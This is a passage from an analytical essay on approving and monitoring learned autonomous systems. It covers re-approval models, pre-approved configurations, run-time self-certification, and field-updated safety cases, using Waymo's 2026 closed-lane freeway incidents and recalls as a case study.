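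Learned systems are especially hard to re-approve. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, explain that the Royal Navy checks separately whether equipment is safe to operate and whether people operate it safely. British road rules also separate the two checks, with a vehicle inspection and a driving licence. A learned system is both the equipment and the operator. Spayne and colleagues argue that training authorities are not equipped to validate its training data, and that equipment authorities cannot use their normal software integrity ratings because its decisions are unpredictable.

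They propose a third kind of approval, "safe to operate itself safely", which would last throughout the system's life and add to the ordinary checks on hardware and software. The model was still hypothetical and they were testing it through interviews, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. Their argument about unpredictability also goes a little too far. Testers can measure how often a system fails without predicting each decision, provided that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Relearning breaks that condition because it may change a network's behaviour overnight, whereas human drivers change slowly enough for a licence to last for decades.

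### Approving a set of configurations in advance

A ship that repairs its own software in mid-ocean cannot wait for a surveyor to inspect the repair, but it could switch to another configuration that the regulator has already approved. Similarly, US law allows a medical device manufacturer to have a plan for future changes approved together with the device, and then make those changes without a new application.

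The set of acceptable combinations must be small enough to check. If a ship has four equal power units and needs any two, 11 combinations are acceptable. Since the units are identical, it may be enough to test the ship with two, three and four of them running. But 20 different components that can each be on or off give more than a million combinations. If each combination needs 3,000 successful tests, testing them all would take over three billion tests.

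Engineers have to group similar configurations and test the worst case in each group. This fails when they misidentify the worst case. For example, a ship may seem safer with all its pumps running than with half of them, but running them all might overload a generator that could handle half. Engineers can use fault injection to look for such interactions, but it cannot rule them all out.

Listing the possible configurations in advance works for restarts, switches to spares and returns to an earlier software version. It can also work for a robot that chooses from a fixed set of gaits. But a controller that keeps learning, or an AI agent that writes a new program, produces configurations that nobody could have listed. For those, the regulator can instead approve limits on behaviour, which a run-time monitor enforces as long as its information about the outside world is correct.

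The operational envelope in IMO's code is a modest version of this idea, since it includes foreseeable degraded states such as the loss of a pump. It only works if the ship detects that it has left the envelope, which can be hard when the cause is wear. Brakes, for example, can slowly lose a third of their force without any signal that they no longer match the tested configuration.

### Self-certification at run time

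Fisher and colleagues propose that the machine itself assess whether it "remains within the bounds under which it was certified", which they call self-certification. If it concludes that its existing approval no longer covers its condition, it can act to keep the problem from getting worse, but it cannot renew its own approval.

For this it needs a safety model, which contains the limits and assumptions from the original approval, and a self model, which describes its parts and their current health. Two further models cover its tasks and its dealings with people. Fisher and colleagues illustrate the method with an uncrewed aircraft whose antenna is damaged:

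1. The approval requires the aircraft to send its flight status to the ground at least once a second. In logical notation, this is □♦≤1 *send*, where □ means "always" and ♦≤1 means "within one second".
2. According to the self model, the antenna works if, and only if, the aircraft can both send and receive.
3. The health sensors report that the antenna no longer works.
4. A monitor concludes that the aircraft cannot send, so it no longer meets the requirement.
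5. The decision-making software looks for another way to send the data. If there is none, the aircraft makes an emergency landing.

The conclusion in step 4 does not follow from the rule in step 2, because a broken antenna means only that sending or receiving has failed, and the aircraft may still be able to send. Fisher and colleagues mention this possibility when they discuss the response. This mistake would cause a false alarm at worst, but a similar mistake in the other direction could keep an aircraft flying outside its approval. The models therefore need verification as much as the machine does.

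Building the monitors is also laborious because safety cases are mostly long, informal documents, so Fisher and colleagues expect engineers to write the first ones by hand. The self model also has to account for wear. A monitor can easily detect that a sensor is reporting 10 times a second instead of 20, but it is harder to detect that a sensor still reporting on time has slowly lost its calibration.

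The proposal limits the danger of a machine assessing its own fitness by letting it withdraw itself from service but not extend its approval. However, a machine that fails to detect a problem keeps operating as if it still had approval.

The proof-test formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If a machine drifts outside its approved limits about once in ten years and surveyors find this at their yearly visit, it spends about 5 per cent of its time outside the limits (0.1 × 1 / 2). If self-certification immediately catches 90 per cent of these cases, the figure falls to 0.5 per cent. Like the monthly valve test, self-certification shortens exposure only to the faults it can find, and surveyors still have to find the rest.

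The proposal is an architecture with one worked example and no experiments, so its real detection rate is unknown. It seems most promising for damage and wear, which leave traces inside the machine. It would help less with a robotaxi that enters a closed lane because it fails to detect the closure, since all the car's parts are working and its software still places it inside its operating domain.

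### Safety cases updated from the road

Faults of that kind show up in the machines' behaviour. A safety case can account for this by pairing each claim with a measurement from the field and a limit. For instance, the claim that a car recognises closed lanes might hold only while the fleet enters fewer than one in 10,000 of the closed lanes it meets. If the fleet exceeds that limit, the operator has to restrict the cars until there is new evidence.

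Waymo's freeway service shows how hard it is to tell whether a correction has worked. Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, reports 13 incidents in which cars entered closed freeway construction zones, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs they had not recognised. Waymo stopped its freeway trips in May 2026. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* dates the incidents to April and May and reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June.

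Newsradio WOOD's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported that the cars had returned to the freeways by 30 July with software meant to improve how they recognise such scenes and choose routes. Rivers lists eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. A day after three cars drove into one construction zone, another briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

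California then banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo paused freeway trips nationwide on 18 November and filed a recall for its whole fleet. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy and keeping the cars off freeways. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

Incidents occurred roughly every four days in both periods, if the first is counted from 1 April. The July update may still have helped, because the fleet had grown and the cars may have met more closed lanes in the autumn. Outsiders cannot calculate the failure rate without knowing how many closed lanes the cars met, but a large improvement is unlikely unless that number rose a great deal.

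The update may have looked successful at first. At the old rate of one incident every four days, 12 days without an incident would have been enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen. The recall documents count incidents only from 1 October. If there really were none in August and September, the same calculation would have shown at least a fivefold improvement. But it assumes that every day is alike, and roadworks and freeway traffic change with the season. The three incidents on 9 November also suggest that one badly understood closure can affect several cars, so incidents may not be independent.

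A better check would replay the 13 original incidents in simulation, then test the cars on closures that the programmers had not seen while writing the update. If the cars pass the original 13 but fail on the new closures, the programmers may have corrected only those 13 scenes. Waymo may have done such tests, but the recall reports do not describe any.

Some situations are hard to test for. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that much of driving is social behaviour, and that police who improvise a roadblock deliberately suspend the normal rules. He asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not an officer, or if a diversion leads onto a freeway it is not allowed to use. He expects companies to solve such problems one at a time as they come up. This is a fair argument for updating safety cases from experience, since no initial list of situations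 would be complete.

It also means that people on the road take part in the experiment. An operator can reduce their risk by acting on warning signs before anyone is hurt. The closed-lane recalls did this, at least in that they followed incidents without collisions. Late braking for a lane closure, or a call to a remote operator at one, could be an even earlier warning sign.

Another weakness is that the operator both collects the data and writes the safety argument. After an incident, it could redefine what counts as a closed lane or decide that the circumstances were too unusual to matter. Waymo described the closed-lane events as arising in unusual circumstances, although 24 had occurred in about seven months. A regulator can guard against this by agreeing the limits, and the response to exceeding them, before the service starts, and by checking how many closed lanes the vehicles encountered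 as well as how many they entered.

The limits also have to allow enough time to gather good evidence. To show a tenfold improvement over one incident every four days, the fleet would have needed to drive on the freeways for 120 days without an incident, until late November. Waymo could spread that exposure over a longer period by starting with a few cars, on routes with no planned roadworks, and adding more as the record grows. This would be safer, but the cars would meet few closed lanes, so most of the evidence on how they handle them would have to come from a test track.
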